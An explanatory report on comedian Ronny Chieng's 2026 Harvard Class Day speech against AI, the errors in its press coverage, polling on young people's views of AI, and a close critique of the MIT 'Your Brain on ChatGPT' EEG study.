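# Ronny Chieng's "destroy AI" speech to Harvard's Class of 2026, and the evidence for what it claimed

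## What happened at Harvard, and why did the graduates cheer?

On Wednesday 27 May 2026 the comedian Ronny Chieng told the graduating seniors of Harvard College that their generation's mission was to destroy artificial intelligence (AI). He was the guest speaker at Class Day, which seniors celebrate the day before Commencement, the formal graduation ceremony. Among many jokes, he argued that heavy use of chatbots such as ChatGPT weakens thinking, that AI gives able people an advantage while making mediocre ones dumber, and that letting a machine create things takes away the fun of creating them. For the point about thinking, he cited a 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on "cognitive debt", the study's term for possible later harm to thinking and memory from letting an AI do mental work now. Clips of the speech went viral and kept circulating into June.

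The students invited Chieng. Class Day consists of student speeches, awards and a guest invited by the class, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Funny but serious, Chieng issues an AI warning to grads* (2026). Two officers of the Class Committee, Charisma Chen and Mohan Hathi, welcomed him in the university's announcement, the Harvard Gazette's *Ronny Chieng named Class Day speaker* (2026). Hathi praised Chieng as "unafraid to ask hard questions".

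Chieng is a correspondent and rotating host of *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme on the American channel Comedy Central. He was born in Malaysia and grew up in Singapore and New Hampshire. He earned degrees in law and commerce at the University of Melbourne and started in comedy in that city. He moved to New York in 2015 after joining *The Daily Show*, and has since released three stand-up specials on Netflix and acted in films including *Crazy Rich Asians* and *M3GAN*. His career doesn't make him an authority on AI or on how people learn, and he didn't claim to be one. He described himself on stage as a dumbass who couldn't get into Harvard.

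Chieng spoke before June, at Class Day, which was the day before Commencement. People often call the speech a June commencement address, and much of the world did see the clips in June. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s 375th Commencement Exercises* (2026) names Chieng as the Class Day speaker and another comedian, Conan O'Brien, who received an honorary doctorate, as the Commencement speaker. David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, also spoke at Class Day, and opened by telling the seniors that the very special day was tomorrow (Harvard College, *2026 Class Day Speech*, 2026). Some press coverage made similar mistakes. Tangermann, in *Harvard Graduation Speaker Unloads on AI in Profanity-Loaded Tirade*, wrote of a "commencement speech" at a Class Day event, and General, in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*, wrongly dated the speech to a Tuesday.

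### The room and the video

Chieng opened by swearing at AI three times in a row. The crowd answered with "a roar of approval", according to Harvard Magazine's *Ronny Chieng Tells Harvard to ‘Destroy AI’ as Graduates Cheer* (2026). The article also reports that the crowd included the seniors' friends and families, which most of the viral coverage left out. Chieng thanked the crowd for agreeing and joked that he had prepared a completely different speech in case they turned on him, according to Financial Express' *‘Destroy AI, kill it’* (2026).

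Mint's *‘Destroy AI’* (2026) gives the fullest account of when the audience laughed and clapped. Its prose is breathless, so its list of moments is more useful than its adjectives. The audience clapped loudly at the call to destroy AI. It gave long applause to Chieng's mockery of people who boast that AI answers their email, and applauded again at a story about a friend who had AI summarise a book on Buddhism. It also cheered several things that have little to do with the merits of AI, including a dig at MIT, Harvard's neighbour and rival, and the suggestion that Harvard graduates were probably clever enough to profit from AI and could "run up the score" on everybody else. It laughed loudly, too, at a joke about the size of Harvard's endowment and the wage demands of its striking graduate students.

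The number of people who watched the speech afterwards is uncertain. IBTimes UK's *'F**k AI, F**k It to Death'* (2026) reported "millions of views" on Instagram and other platforms, but gave no source for the total and no count for any one clip. The figure is plausible for a video that news sites on several continents picked up, but it is best quoted as an impression.

Much of the coverage treated the cheering as the news. In *The Daily Show's Ronny Chieng finally finds AI commencement speech*, The A.V. Club described the speech in its headline as one graduates wouldn't boo. Graduates had been booing commencement speakers since early May. According to KVPR's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026), students at the University of Central Florida booed the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield on 8 May for calling AI the next industrial revolution, students at Middle Tennessee State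 University booed the record executive Scott Borchetta a day later, and students at the University of Arizona repeatedly booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on 15 May. At Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, a new AI system reading out the names got some wrong and missed others, and the audience booed when the president explained that AI was reading them.

### What young people thought of AI that spring

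Two students gave their reasons to NPR, the American public radio network. Maggie Simmons, about to graduate from the University of Denver, worried about the environment, harm to Black and minority communities, and an unregulated technology taking her classmates' jobs. Kareen Gill, who had just finished a political science degree at American University, said her generation was excited at first by a tool that could write an essay for them, but now didn't want it interfering with the jobs they had worked four years to qualify for. She thought she was already seeing fewer internships and entry-level jobs.

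Gallup's *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs* (2026) reports similar worry in a larger sample of 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29, surveyed from 24 February to 4 March 2026. The share who felt hopeful about AI had fallen from 27% to 18% in a year, and the share who felt excited had fallen 14 points to 22%. Anger had risen nine points to 31%, while anxiety stayed at 42%. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49%, so respondents were not uniformly hostile.

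Feelings about AI were closely tied to how often people used it. Among people who used AI every day, 38% felt hopeful and 18% angry; among people who never used it, 2% felt hopeful and 59% angry. A single survey can't show whether using AI makes people like it or liking it makes them use it. But daily users had also become less hopeful and excited over the year, by 11 and 18 points respectively, while their anger barely changed.

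When Chieng warned the Harvard graduates of cognitive debt, he was telling them something that most young people already believed. Eight in ten Gallup respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that using AI tools would make it harder for them to learn in the future. The figure was 83% among adults and 74% among schoolchildren, as WPXI (2026) reported. In a survey that the research organisation RAND published in March, 67% of students said that more use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking, up more than ten points in ten months, according to MeriTalk SLG's *AI use for homework jumps schools urged to clarify rules* (2026). It takes experiments to settle whether they are right.

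These same young people use AI a great deal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, estimates that four out of five American high school and college students use it for schoolwork, most commonly for research, editing essays and brainstorming. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports that 57% of college students in a large October 2025 poll used it in their coursework at least weekly, even though about half said their college discouraged or banned it. The respondents came from an opt-in online panel, which is a weaker basis than Gallup had for its survey of 14-to-29-year-olds. RAND found that use and worry rose together, with the share of students using AI for homework increasing from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December.

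*The Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, surveys each senior class, which makes it a better source on the graduates than any national poll. Its 2026 survey closed twelve days before Chieng spoke, so the speech cannot have influenced the answers. Robinson, Kettles and colleagues (2026) report in *The Graduating Class of 2026 by the numbers* that the *Crimson* emailed 1,714 seniors and received 680 replies between 3 and 15 May, a response rate of 40%. The respondents roughly matched the class in sex and race, but the *Crimson* did not adjust the results for other possible differences between those who replied and those who did not.

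In the academic chapter of the same feature, Lemann and Ory (2026) report that 64% of the seniors used AI daily or several times a week and that only 11% had never used it. A third had used it on an assignment when the instructor did not allow it. A plurality, 43%, said AI had harmed their education at Harvard, while 33% said it had improved it and 21% said neither. These students arrived a few months before ChatGPT existed, so they were about as well placed as any class to see the change happen. Because 64% and 43% add up to more than 100%, at least 7% of the respondents, and possibly far more, both used AI often and thought it had harmed their education.

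### The polls since

Young adults are still wary of AI. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults its regular question about AI in daily life from 22 to 28 June, soon after the clips appeared. The table gives the results from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Year | Under 30: more concerned than excited | Under 30: more excited than concerned | All adults: more concerned than excited |
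| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | 38% |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 50% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 52% |

Concern about AI among adults under 30 rose by eight points in each of the last two years, and in 2026 it passed half for the first time. There is little reason to credit Chieng, since the rise in the year of his speech was the same size as the rise the year before. Young adults were mostly catching up with older people, as those 65 and over were still the most concerned, at 59%. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to leave the United States with fewer jobs over the next 20 years also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in June 2026.

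Some of the anger at AI is probably anger about rent and work. Generation Lab later polled 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 for Axios, between 29 July and 4 August. Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*, reports that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Only 3% said it had happened to them, and Talev notes that research suggests the true share of job losses is smaller than respondents thought. Yet 71% said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs Generation Lab, thought that respondents disapproved of everything, including both political parties and the economy, and that AI was an easy single thing to blame. He may well be partly right, since 78% of the same respondents expected that finding a job now would be somewhat or very difficult. Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*, reports that leaders of Harvard's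 Institute of Politics spoke that autumn of a disillusionment among the young that extended to the health of American democracy.

### What applause can show

Some critics would rather that no graduation speaker had mentioned AI at all. *Dear commencement speakers stop talking about generative AI* (2026), in the student newspaper Seattle Spectator, attributed the irritation to fatigue with a technology that students meet everywhere. A Semafor columnist joked that dogs and food were safer topics, but he allowed an exception for a speaker prepared to fight the machines like Sarah Connor, the heroine of the *Terminator* films. Chieng came close to doing that. If graduates had only been tired of the subject, they should have groaned at him too, so fatigue cannot be the whole explanation.

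The speechwriter who publishes as dlitt (2026) suggested instead, in *Dear Commencement Speakers*, that graduates were booing the adults in charge of AI and had no particular objection to the technology. He is concerned about AI himself but still uses ChatGPT for things like learning how to clean his dryer. His theory fits Schmidt's case well. It would also explain why a comedian with no stake in the industry, chosen by the students and willing to tease Harvard about its money, was received more warmly than three executives.

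That explanation fits Caulfield less well, because she sells real estate. Fortune's *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (2026) reports that the graduates cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in their lives only a few years ago, then jeered when she said that it was now in the palm of their hand. The same crowd was responding to the same speaker moments apart, so dislike of her can't explain the difference, and at least some of the noise that spring was about AI itself.

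The cheering at Harvard is harder to interpret. Relatives were cheering along with the seniors, and the noise doesn't show how many people stayed quiet. People laugh at a well-built joke whether or not they share the opinion it expresses, and an audience is more generous when it has just been called clever. Chieng had also exempted research in medicine and physics, so a senior who planned to use AI in a laboratory could clap without inconsistency. The cheering is good evidence that a large part of the crowd enjoyed hearing someone insult AI after a season of speakers praising it. The *Crimson* survey is a much better measure of what the class believed. In it, a third of the seniors thought AI had improved their education, and nearly two thirds used it several times a week or more, so some of the people cheering had very likely used it that week.

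### Terms

Five terms recur in the research on Chieng's claims.

- A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples.
- A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.
- Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, as when one writes a shopping list instead of remembering it.
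- A preprint is a research paper that its authors make public before other scientists have reviewed it for a journal.
- A randomised experiment is a study that assigns people to conditions by chance, for example to write an essay with or without an LLM, so that researchers can put later differences between the groups down to the condition.

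## What did Chieng argue about AI, and how much of it was a joke?

Chieng's call to destroy AI was a joke, and his only plan for doing it came from a *Terminator* film. His serious complaint was that people are letting chatbots do thinking and creative work that they would be better off doing themselves. He acknowledged that some people will gain from AI.

### The speech in order

Chieng led into AI with a joke about grade inflation. Harvard had recently announced reforms to give fewer A's, and he claimed not to see the point, since more A's make everyone look better. He used the mention of A's to start swearing at AI, which he called stupid and always wrong. As proof, he offered its advice to take a bus from New York and some embarrassing facts about Harvard that he pretended were AI hallucinations.

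He then turned to the other graduation speakers, who had been telling students to master AI, and said the graduates' real mission was to destroy it. They would have to capture an AI, reprogram it to side with humanity, take over its time-travel technology and send it back to defeat the current AI before it became sentient. The plan itself relies on a friendly AI, and it is roughly the plot of *Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, in which a reprogrammed killer robot returns from the future to help stop the rise of the machines.

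Next he raised an objection on the audience's behalf, asking about breakthroughs in medicine and physics. He told the imaginary objector, "Shut up, nerd," then agreed that people who use AI for that purpose are not the problem. He was talking about the "accumulation of cognitive debt" from excessive use of LLMs, citing the MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which had 54 participants. Complex's *Ronny Chieng's 'F\*ck AI' Speech Met With Cheers From Harvard Graduates* quotes the joke that followed, in which he guessed that Harvard students had been too busy giving each other A's and said they were welcome to boo MIT, AI and themselves.

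After the study, Chieng turned to people who boast that AI can read their email, summarise it and draft a reply. He said he could do all that himself, so these people needed AI just to match someone who couldn't get into Harvard. AI, he argued, would end up "making mediocre people dumber". In a more elaborate version of this claim, quoted by IBTimes UK, he said that getting an actual advantage from AI will require a "minimum escape velocity of intelligence". Escape velocity is the speed an object needs to leave a planet and never fall back, so Chieng was describing a threshold. People above it would benefit from AI, and everyone else would get dumber. He told the graduates that they were probably above it.

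Chieng did acknowledge a use for AI. He said it can be the fuel, "but fuel is useless if you can't kindle the fire". Summify's *Ronny Chieng Address*, a machine-made summary of Harvard's video, also describes a joke about regression analysis, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with others. The summary is too garbled to reconstruct the joke, but the point seems to be that a person has to understand the method before AI can help with it.

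The rest of Chieng's argument was about creative work. He said untalented people love bragging that AI helps them draft speeches, scripts and podcasts. Rude Vulture's *Comedian Ronny Chieng* (2026) quotes him adding promotional videos for cage fights at the White House, which he said would have looked like AI even if someone had filmed them for real. He argued that these people miss that "the creating is the fun part". For him, the best part of writing comedy is working out the puzzle of a joke, and the self-regard that comes from having done something difficult.

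As an example, Chieng described a friend to whom he had recommended *Buddhism Made Simple*. The friend had AI summarise it in ten seconds and, Chieng said, did not reach enlightenment. According to Mint, Chieng's tone became sincere as he said that the journey is more than a way of acquiring skills and is "the point of all this". He immediately joked that maybe the real Harvard was the friends they had made along the way.

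Chieng said the coming battle would set substance against shallow knowledge, mastery against faking it, and good taste against tackiness. He said a different battle, between humans and AI, was "at least two months away". He trusted the graduates to put in the work to be on the right side. Much of the rest of the speech was general advice about life. Harvard University's *Commencement 2026* (2026) mentions only that advice in its one-line description of the speech, which says Chieng urges students to follow their passions and find clarity of purpose.

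Chieng came back to AI at the end of the speech. He asked the graduates to think of the people who had helped them, then imagined younger people coming to them for advice one day soon. The graduates could tell them to be kind and joyful, he said, "but for the love of God, help me destroy these machines first".

### Did he tell the graduates to be scared?

Two outlets print opposite versions of one sentence. The Harvard Gazette quotes Chieng on cognitive debt and, after an ellipsis, continues, "This is why you should be scared of AI." My Modern Met has "This is why you guys shouldn't be scared of AI" and includes the words around it. In that version, Chieng says just before the sentence that this is actually good news, then explains right after it that AI will make mediocre people dumber.

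Chieng very probably said "shouldn't." He introduced his reason as good news, and it would comfort a Harvard graduate who expects to compete with mediocre people. "Shouldn't" also fits his remark soon afterwards about running up the score on everyone else. The Gazette replaces the "good news" line with an ellipsis, and its report is imprecise elsewhere too. It expands LLM as "language learning models" and rewords the punchline about email.

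Tangermann still printed the "should" version, and so did Boing Boing's *Harvard students cheer graduation speaker encouraging them to mercilessly destroy AI* (2026). Both cut the passage in the same places as the Gazette, so they probably copied it and don't count as independent evidence. Boing Boing also joined the sentence directly to the line about the coming battle, which comes from a later part of the speech.

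The difference changes who is in danger. With "should", Chieng was warning the graduates about their own minds, whereas with "shouldn't" he was reassuring them that the damage would mostly happen to other people, which is ruder and funnier. The graduates still had to put in the work, though.

### The argument without the jokes

Put as plainly as possible, the serious argument runs like this:

1. Excessive use of LLMs costs people some of their ability to think.
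2. Only people who already grasp the fundamentals of a subject gain much from using AI in it. Others get worse.
3. Making and learning things is worth doing for its own sake, and people who have AI do it for them miss out on that.
4. So graduates should learn their craft first, and should not hand over to AI the thinking and making that the craft consists of.

Experiments can test the first two premises. The third is mostly a judgement about what is valuable, and it could be true even if the other two were false. Someone whose mind suffered no harm from having AI write their jokes would still have missed the pleasure of writing them. Harvard Magazine reports that Chieng also used the value of the journey to explain why AI-generated work isn't as good. That is a separate claim, and it doesn't follow, because the effort that goes into a piece of work doesn't determine how good it is.

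The second premise is ambiguous. An "escape velocity of intelligence" could be a trait that people either have or lack, as the phrase suggests, or knowledge that they can acquire. Chieng's remarks about kindling the fire, mastery and putting in the work make more sense if he meant knowledge. His conclusion also depends on that reading, because telling people to learn their craft would be little help if they lacked a fixed trait. FeedBagel's *Chieng Warns Harvard Graduates Against Over-Reliance on AI*, an automated summary of the *Crimson*'s report, takes him to mean that AI benefits only those who already understand the fundamentals of their field.

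The first and second premises are also in some tension, because the danger depends on how much a person uses AI in the first and on how able the person is in the second. Chieng didn't say what happens to a brilliant graduate who uses a chatbot all day, or how much use is excessive. His advice to learn the craft first is sensible in both cases, but a graduate who remembered only the flattering half of the speech might conclude that they aren't at risk of cognitive debt.

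The email joke is the weakest part of the argument. Chieng treated handing over a task as proof that a person can't do it, but people who write good emails may want to save time, just as executives have long left letters to their secretaries. Rude Vulture defends the joke by arguing that a tool which does what any capable person can do unaided makes up for a missing ability. That will be true of some users. The first premise would give a better defence, since people who never write their own emails may get worse at it. The third premise doesn't support the joke, because few people write email for fun.

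Chieng's arguments don't justify abolishing AI. For that, he would have had to argue that people can't be trusted to use it in moderation, or that its harm outweighs the scientific benefits he had just acknowledged. He argued neither, and if his second premise is true, some people are right to use AI. The published quotations don't include the usual arguments for halting AI, such as its energy use or job losses, and he treated a machine uprising as a joke.

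The A.V. Club called Chieng "only half-joking" and understood that he was objecting to a particular kind of AI use. Harvard Magazine's later round-up of the week also reported that he urged seniors not to outsource their creativity. The Gazette overstated his position when it reported that he told the class to apply AI to research in medicine and physics, because he said only that people who do so are not the problem.

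### What the exaggeration does

In *Comedian Ronny Chieng says, 'AI is just gonna end up making mediocre people dumber'* (Tom's Guide), Amanda Caswell, who uses chatbots every day for her job, described the speech as "an exaggeration meant to wake up a crowd" that also contained a real warning. This seems right. "Destroy AI" reverses the advice to "master AI" that graduates had been hearing all season. Without the swearing, Chieng's advice was fairly conventional. A day earlier, Harvard's president, Alan Garber, had told the same class that there would always be value in "toiling laboriously" to reach new levels of understanding.

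Joking also let Chieng say things that would have sounded contemptuous from a professor. He told Harvard graduates that mediocre people were about to get dumber and that the graduates could profit from it, and he got away with it partly because he had cast himself as the dumbass. Saying "Shut up, nerd" also let him concede the most obvious objection to destroying AI while seeming to dismiss it.

The drawback is that it's hard to pin down exactly what he was claiming. If someone replies that AI is often right, he can say he was only joking, and a viewer who sees a clip of the opening hears the call to destroy AI without the exemption for science. Still, most of the speech is easy to sort into jokes and sincere claims. The time machine, the claim that AI is "always wrong" and the war two months away were jokes. He plainly meant what he said about the pleasure of making things, which he explained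 from his own work and repeated as advice. The claim about mediocre people is somewhere in between. He made it more than once and his "good news" depends on it, but he was also flattering the audience.

### Other errors in the coverage

Some outlets report that Chieng tore up his speech on stage, probably because somebody took a joke literally. Resonate's *Daily Show Star Ronny Chieng Rips Up Harvard Speech* (2026) says he shredded his notes, and AcademicJobs' *Ronny Chieng Stuns Harvard Graduates with Passionate AI Warning at Class Day* adds that what followed was unscripted. Complex and Financial Express quote only his joke about having a different speech in reserve, and Harvard Magazine's report from the day doesn't mention any tearing. The rest of the speech doesn't sound improvised either, since it cites a named study, gives precise figures about Harvard and returns to its opening theme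 in the last line.

That last line has also been quoted out of context. IBTimes UK and General present it as Chieng's direct appeal to the audience, and Resonate attaches it to the passage about mastery and faking it. In Harvard Magazine's fuller quotation, he is giving the graduates something to say to the next generation, so the "me" who wants help destroying the machines is a Harvard graduate some years from now.

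Tangermann brought up the phrase "cognitive surrender", which means dropping your own reasoning and adopting an AI model's views. Boing Boing then listed it among the things Chieng talked about, but he doesn't use the phrase in any quotation. Boing Boing also reports that he said AI has ruined the fun of cheating, a remark that none of the other reports quotes.

Machine-written pages are even less reliable. Summify's summary presents Chieng's joke about Harvard hallucinations as a genuine complaint about accuracy, although the facts he was pretending to doubt were true. FeedBagel describes Harvard's president, Garber, as "likely more optimistic" about AI and contrasts him with Chieng, but Garber's praise of laborious toil was close to Chieng's own theme. FeedBagel's two quotations from the speech match those in IBTimes UK and Mint.

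UniLink's *Speech Overview* (2026) appears to be almost entirely invented. It misdates the speech to 28 May, titles it "Your Degree Is a License to Ask Dumb Questions", and describes slides showing salary benchmarks. The line it calls the most quoted, "Failure is the cheapest data you'll ever collect", appears in none of the news reports, and the page never mentions that Chieng attacked AI. Its exact viewing figures, including 5.2 million YouTube views by 10 June, are no more trustworthy than the rest.

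## What did the MIT study he cited find, and does it support him?

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 54 people around Boston to write short essays, some with ChatGPT, some with a search engine and some with no help. At first, none of the ChatGPT users could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, and scalp recordings showed weaker links between their brain signals than in people writing unaided. This partly supports Chieng's claim that people think less about work they hand to a chatbot. It doesn't show that anyone became worse at thinking, and the researchers didn't compare able people with mediocre ones.

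### How the experiment worked

Nataliya Kosmyna, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, designed and led the study. Her team reported results for 19 people from MIT, 18 from Wellesley College, ten from Harvard, five from Tufts and two from Northeastern. Most were students, though a few had finished their degrees and worked at the universities as researchers or software engineers.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. Another could use any website except LLMs, with Google's AI answers filtered out. The third had no tools. Everyone stayed in the same group for three sessions. In each session, they had 20 minutes to write an essay on one of three questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, such as whether we should always think before we speak. An interviewer then asked them, among other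 things, whether they could quote a sentence from the essay without looking and how much of it was their own. Two English teachers who knew nothing about the groups scored the essays, as did an LLM-based judge.

The three sessions added up to one hour of writing in a four-month study. The published protocol sets no limit on what people used between sessions, so someone in the no-tools group could have used ChatGPT every day at home.

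Eighteen people came back for an optional fourth session, none of them from the search group. The researchers switched their conditions without warning. The nine who had been using ChatGPT wrote without help, and the nine who had written without help used ChatGPT. Each person chose from the topics they had already written about.

### What an EEG cap records

Participants wrote while wearing 32 electrodes on their heads for electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the tiny voltages that reach the scalp when many brain cells are active together. EEG is fast, taking 500 readings a second in this study, but it shows only roughly where in the brain a signal comes from. The blog post *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* repeats the writer Tim Urban's comparison of EEG to microphones fixed to the outside walls of a baseball stadium, which can pick up a cheer but not a conversation.

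Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues reported on delta (up to 4 cycles a second), theta (4 to 8), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (12 to 30). They associate theta with working memory and alpha with attention directed inwards, but no band is a simple measure of how hard someone is thinking.

The cap doesn't record connectivity directly. The researchers calculated it by fitting, for each pair of electrodes, a model that predicts the present signal from the recent past:

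X(t) = A₁X(t−1) + A₂X(t−2) + … + AₚX(t−p) + E(t)

Here X(t) holds the voltages at time t, the A's are weights estimated from the data, and E(t) is the part of the signal the model doesn't predict. The model usually used about five previous readings, covering a hundredth of a second. If the recent signal at one electrode helps to predict the signal at another, the method treats this as an influence of the first on the second. It estimates the influence in the other direction separately, so the two can differ.

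Higher connectivity therefore means signals at different places on the scalp predict one another better. It doesn't mean the brain has grown new connections or is working well. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna explains that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. It might come from deeper engagement with a task, inefficient thinking or an overloaded mind.

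### What the brain recordings showed

People who wrote without tools had the highest brain connectivity. By the paper's totals, connectivity was 34% to 48% lower in the search group, depending on the frequency band, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group. The clearest single difference was in the alpha band, in the influence of a site on the left side of the head on one near the right temple. That influence measured 0.053 in the no-tools group and 0.009 in the ChatGPT group.

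The authors also counted the electrode pairs with a statistically significant difference between two groups. The table gives the main counts from their text.

| Group compared with the no-tools group | Band | Pairs stronger without tools | Pairs stronger with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Alpha | 79 | 42 |
| ChatGPT | Theta | 65 | 29 |
| ChatGPT | Delta | 78 | 31 |
| Search engine | Theta | 22 | 4 |
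| Search engine | Delta | 21 | 1 |
| Search engine | Beta | 7 | 11 |

A Twitter thread claimed that ChatGPT reduces brain connectivity by 47%. It had about 17 million impressions in a day, according to *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints*. The 47% probably comes from the first row, since 42 is 47% less than 79. But the 42 pairs are those where the ChatGPT users had the *stronger* connection, so the difference between the two counts doesn't measure a loss of connectivity.

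The paper's summary, that connectivity "systematically scaled down" with the amount of outside help, is also too simple. When the authors compared the ChatGPT and search groups directly, the totals in the alpha band were almost equal, at 0.891 and 0.901. In the theta band, which they link to working memory, the ChatGPT group had the higher total, 0.920 compared with 0.826.

Some difference between the groups was to be expected, because a person writing from scratch types for most of the 20 minutes, while a person using ChatGPT spends more of it reading, pasting and editing. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* points out that it could be very hard to separate an effect on thinking from the difference between typing and reading. The MIT study had no condition that would separate them, such as having participants copy out a text or edit one that another person had written.

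### How many of the differences could be chance?

The 32 electrodes form 32 × 31 = 992 directed pairs, because each can influence the 31 others. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. If ChatGPT had no effect on the brain and the researchers tested all 992 pairs at that threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, about 50 would still pass, because 5% of 992 is 49.6. That count is for one frequency band and one comparison between groups, and the paper covers several of each.

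Kosmyna and colleagues write that they corrected their results using the false discovery rate "when multiple comparisons were involved". This method limits the expected share of false findings among the results counted as significant. At a rate of 5%, about six of the 121 alpha differences between the ChatGPT and no-tools groups would be flukes, which would leave the overall pattern intact.

In *Commentary on Kosmyna*, the most detailed critique of the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) find its description too vague to tell whether the MIT team applied the correction throughout. The paper doesn't state the rate the team used or how they chose the pairs for their "≤1000" tests, and it often omits the test statistics. This matters most for the search group. If the team corrected those results, the 26 theta differences are fairly solid. If they didn't, 26 is fewer than the 50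 expected by chance. The comparison between ChatGPT and no tools is safer, since its counts of 94 to 121 are well above 50 in either case. Even there, neighbouring electrodes pick up much of the same signal, so a single fluke can show up in many pairs.

*The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* goes further and expects hundreds of false positives, probably even after correction. That is too pessimistic, because the correction is meant to prevent them. The blog post is more convincing when it objects that the researchers also analysed word frequencies, named people and places, essay lengths, interview answers and much else. With so many measures, some were bound to look interesting.

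### Could people quote their own essays?

The interview results are easier to interpret than the brain recordings. The table shows how many of the 18 people in each group failed to quote a sentence correctly, and how many said their essay was entirely their own.

| | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed to quote correctly, session 1 | 18 | 3 | 2 |
| Failed to quote correctly, session 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
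| Failed to quote correctly, session 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

In the first session, nobody in the ChatGPT group quoted their essay correctly, and a gap that large is convincing even in a small sample. But most of the gap disappeared once people knew the question was coming. By the third session, two thirds of the ChatGPT users could quote correctly, and with groups of 18, six failures against two could easily be luck. People who expect a question about their essay can evidently remember some of it, even when ChatGPT helped them write it.

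People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted, so the result may be weak evidence about learning. Stanković and colleagues add that LLM-written sentences may be more complex, and that remembering an argument would matter more than reciting a line. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main points, but the MIT paper doesn't report how well they did. Those answers might have shown whether ChatGPT users had understood their own essays.

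The critics also emphasize that the search group quoted from their essays about as well as the group with no tools. If relying on a tool builds up a debt, they argue, people who relied on Google should have shown some of it. This is a good objection to the idea that every kind of outside help has a mental downside, but a weaker one to Chieng, who was complaining about LLMs, not search engines. Search users still had to put their essays into words, which may be what fixes a sentence in memory.

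The ownership results are more mixed than the paper's summary of them. In the first session, fewer search users than ChatGPT users claimed full ownership, and in the second, the two groups were equal. The paper also reports only 15 of the ChatGPT users' answers and 13 of the search users' answers from the first session. By the third session, though, the ChatGPT group claimed clearly less ownership than the other two, which is unsurprising if ChatGPT had written part of their essays. Stanković and colleagues note that the interviewers were asking who wrote the text, so the answers may be accurate reports rather than signs of a damaged sense of agency.

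According to the paper's opening summary, ChatGPT users' essays also scored worse, but the teachers' comments don't support that. The teachers found many of the obviously AI-assisted essays "soulless" and gave them lower marks for content and uniqueness, but higher marks for language, structure and accuracy.

### What happened when people switched?

The fourth session matters most to Chieng's argument because only it could show an effect that outlasts the use of ChatGPT. It is also the weakest part of the study, with nine people switching in each direction.

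When the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, their connectivity in the alpha and beta bands was lower than the no-tools group's had been by its second or third session. The researchers interpret this as under-engagement, perhaps because these people had grown used to help. But it was higher than the no-tools group's connectivity in its first session. In the delta band, the former ChatGPT users' connectivity was about 45% higher than the no-tools group's in its first session and level with that group's in its third.

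Whether the former ChatGPT users look impaired therefore depends on which of the other group's sessions they are compared with. They were writing unaided for the first time in the study, which favors the other group's first session, but they already knew the laboratory and the topic, which favors a later one. A fair test would have included people who wrote without tools in all four sessions and returned to an old topic in the last, but the study had no such group. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one.

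The authors also interpreted low connectivity inconsistently. They suggested that connectivity fell among the ChatGPT users from one session to the next because practice had made their brains more efficient, but that it was low when the same people wrote alone because their brains weren't working hard enough. Either explanation could be true, but the recordings can't show which is.

People who switched the other way, writing three essays unaided before using ChatGPT, showed higher connectivity in every band than the ChatGPT group had in its earlier sessions. In the theta band, for instance, their significant connections summed to 1.087, compared with 0.394, 0.260 and 0.132 in the ChatGPT group's first three sessions. Green called this the opposite of what one might expect. If using ChatGPT simply lowered connectivity, these people should have looked like the other ChatGPT users. They may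 have been comparing its suggestions with what they had written before, or it may have taken effort to use a tool that was new to the task. The comparison is again between different people, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT raised anyone's connectivity above their own earlier level.

The paper contradicts itself on the most important result of the session. Only one person in nine in one group quoted a sentence correctly, compared with seven in nine in the other. The results section says the group that did badly was using ChatGPT in this session, while the discussion says it had used ChatGPT earlier and was now writing alone. Stanković and colleagues noticed the reversal. If the results section is right, the session only repeats the finding that people can't quote text that ChatGPT helped to write. If the discussion is right, ChatGPT users had trouble remembering even an essay they wrote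 themselves, which would be evidence of lasting harm. The abstract agrees with the discussion, but neither version is safe to cite until the authors correct the paper.

A less noticed result is better evidence of a lasting effect. All nine people who had originally written without tools recognised all three of their earlier essay questions, while only three of the nine original ChatGPT users did. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, even with so few people. It suggests that writing with ChatGPT left people with a weaker memory of the subject weeks or months later. But forgetting an essay question is much less serious than losing the ability to think, and the teachers gave good scores to the essays that the former ChatGPT users wrote on their own.

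### The other criticisms

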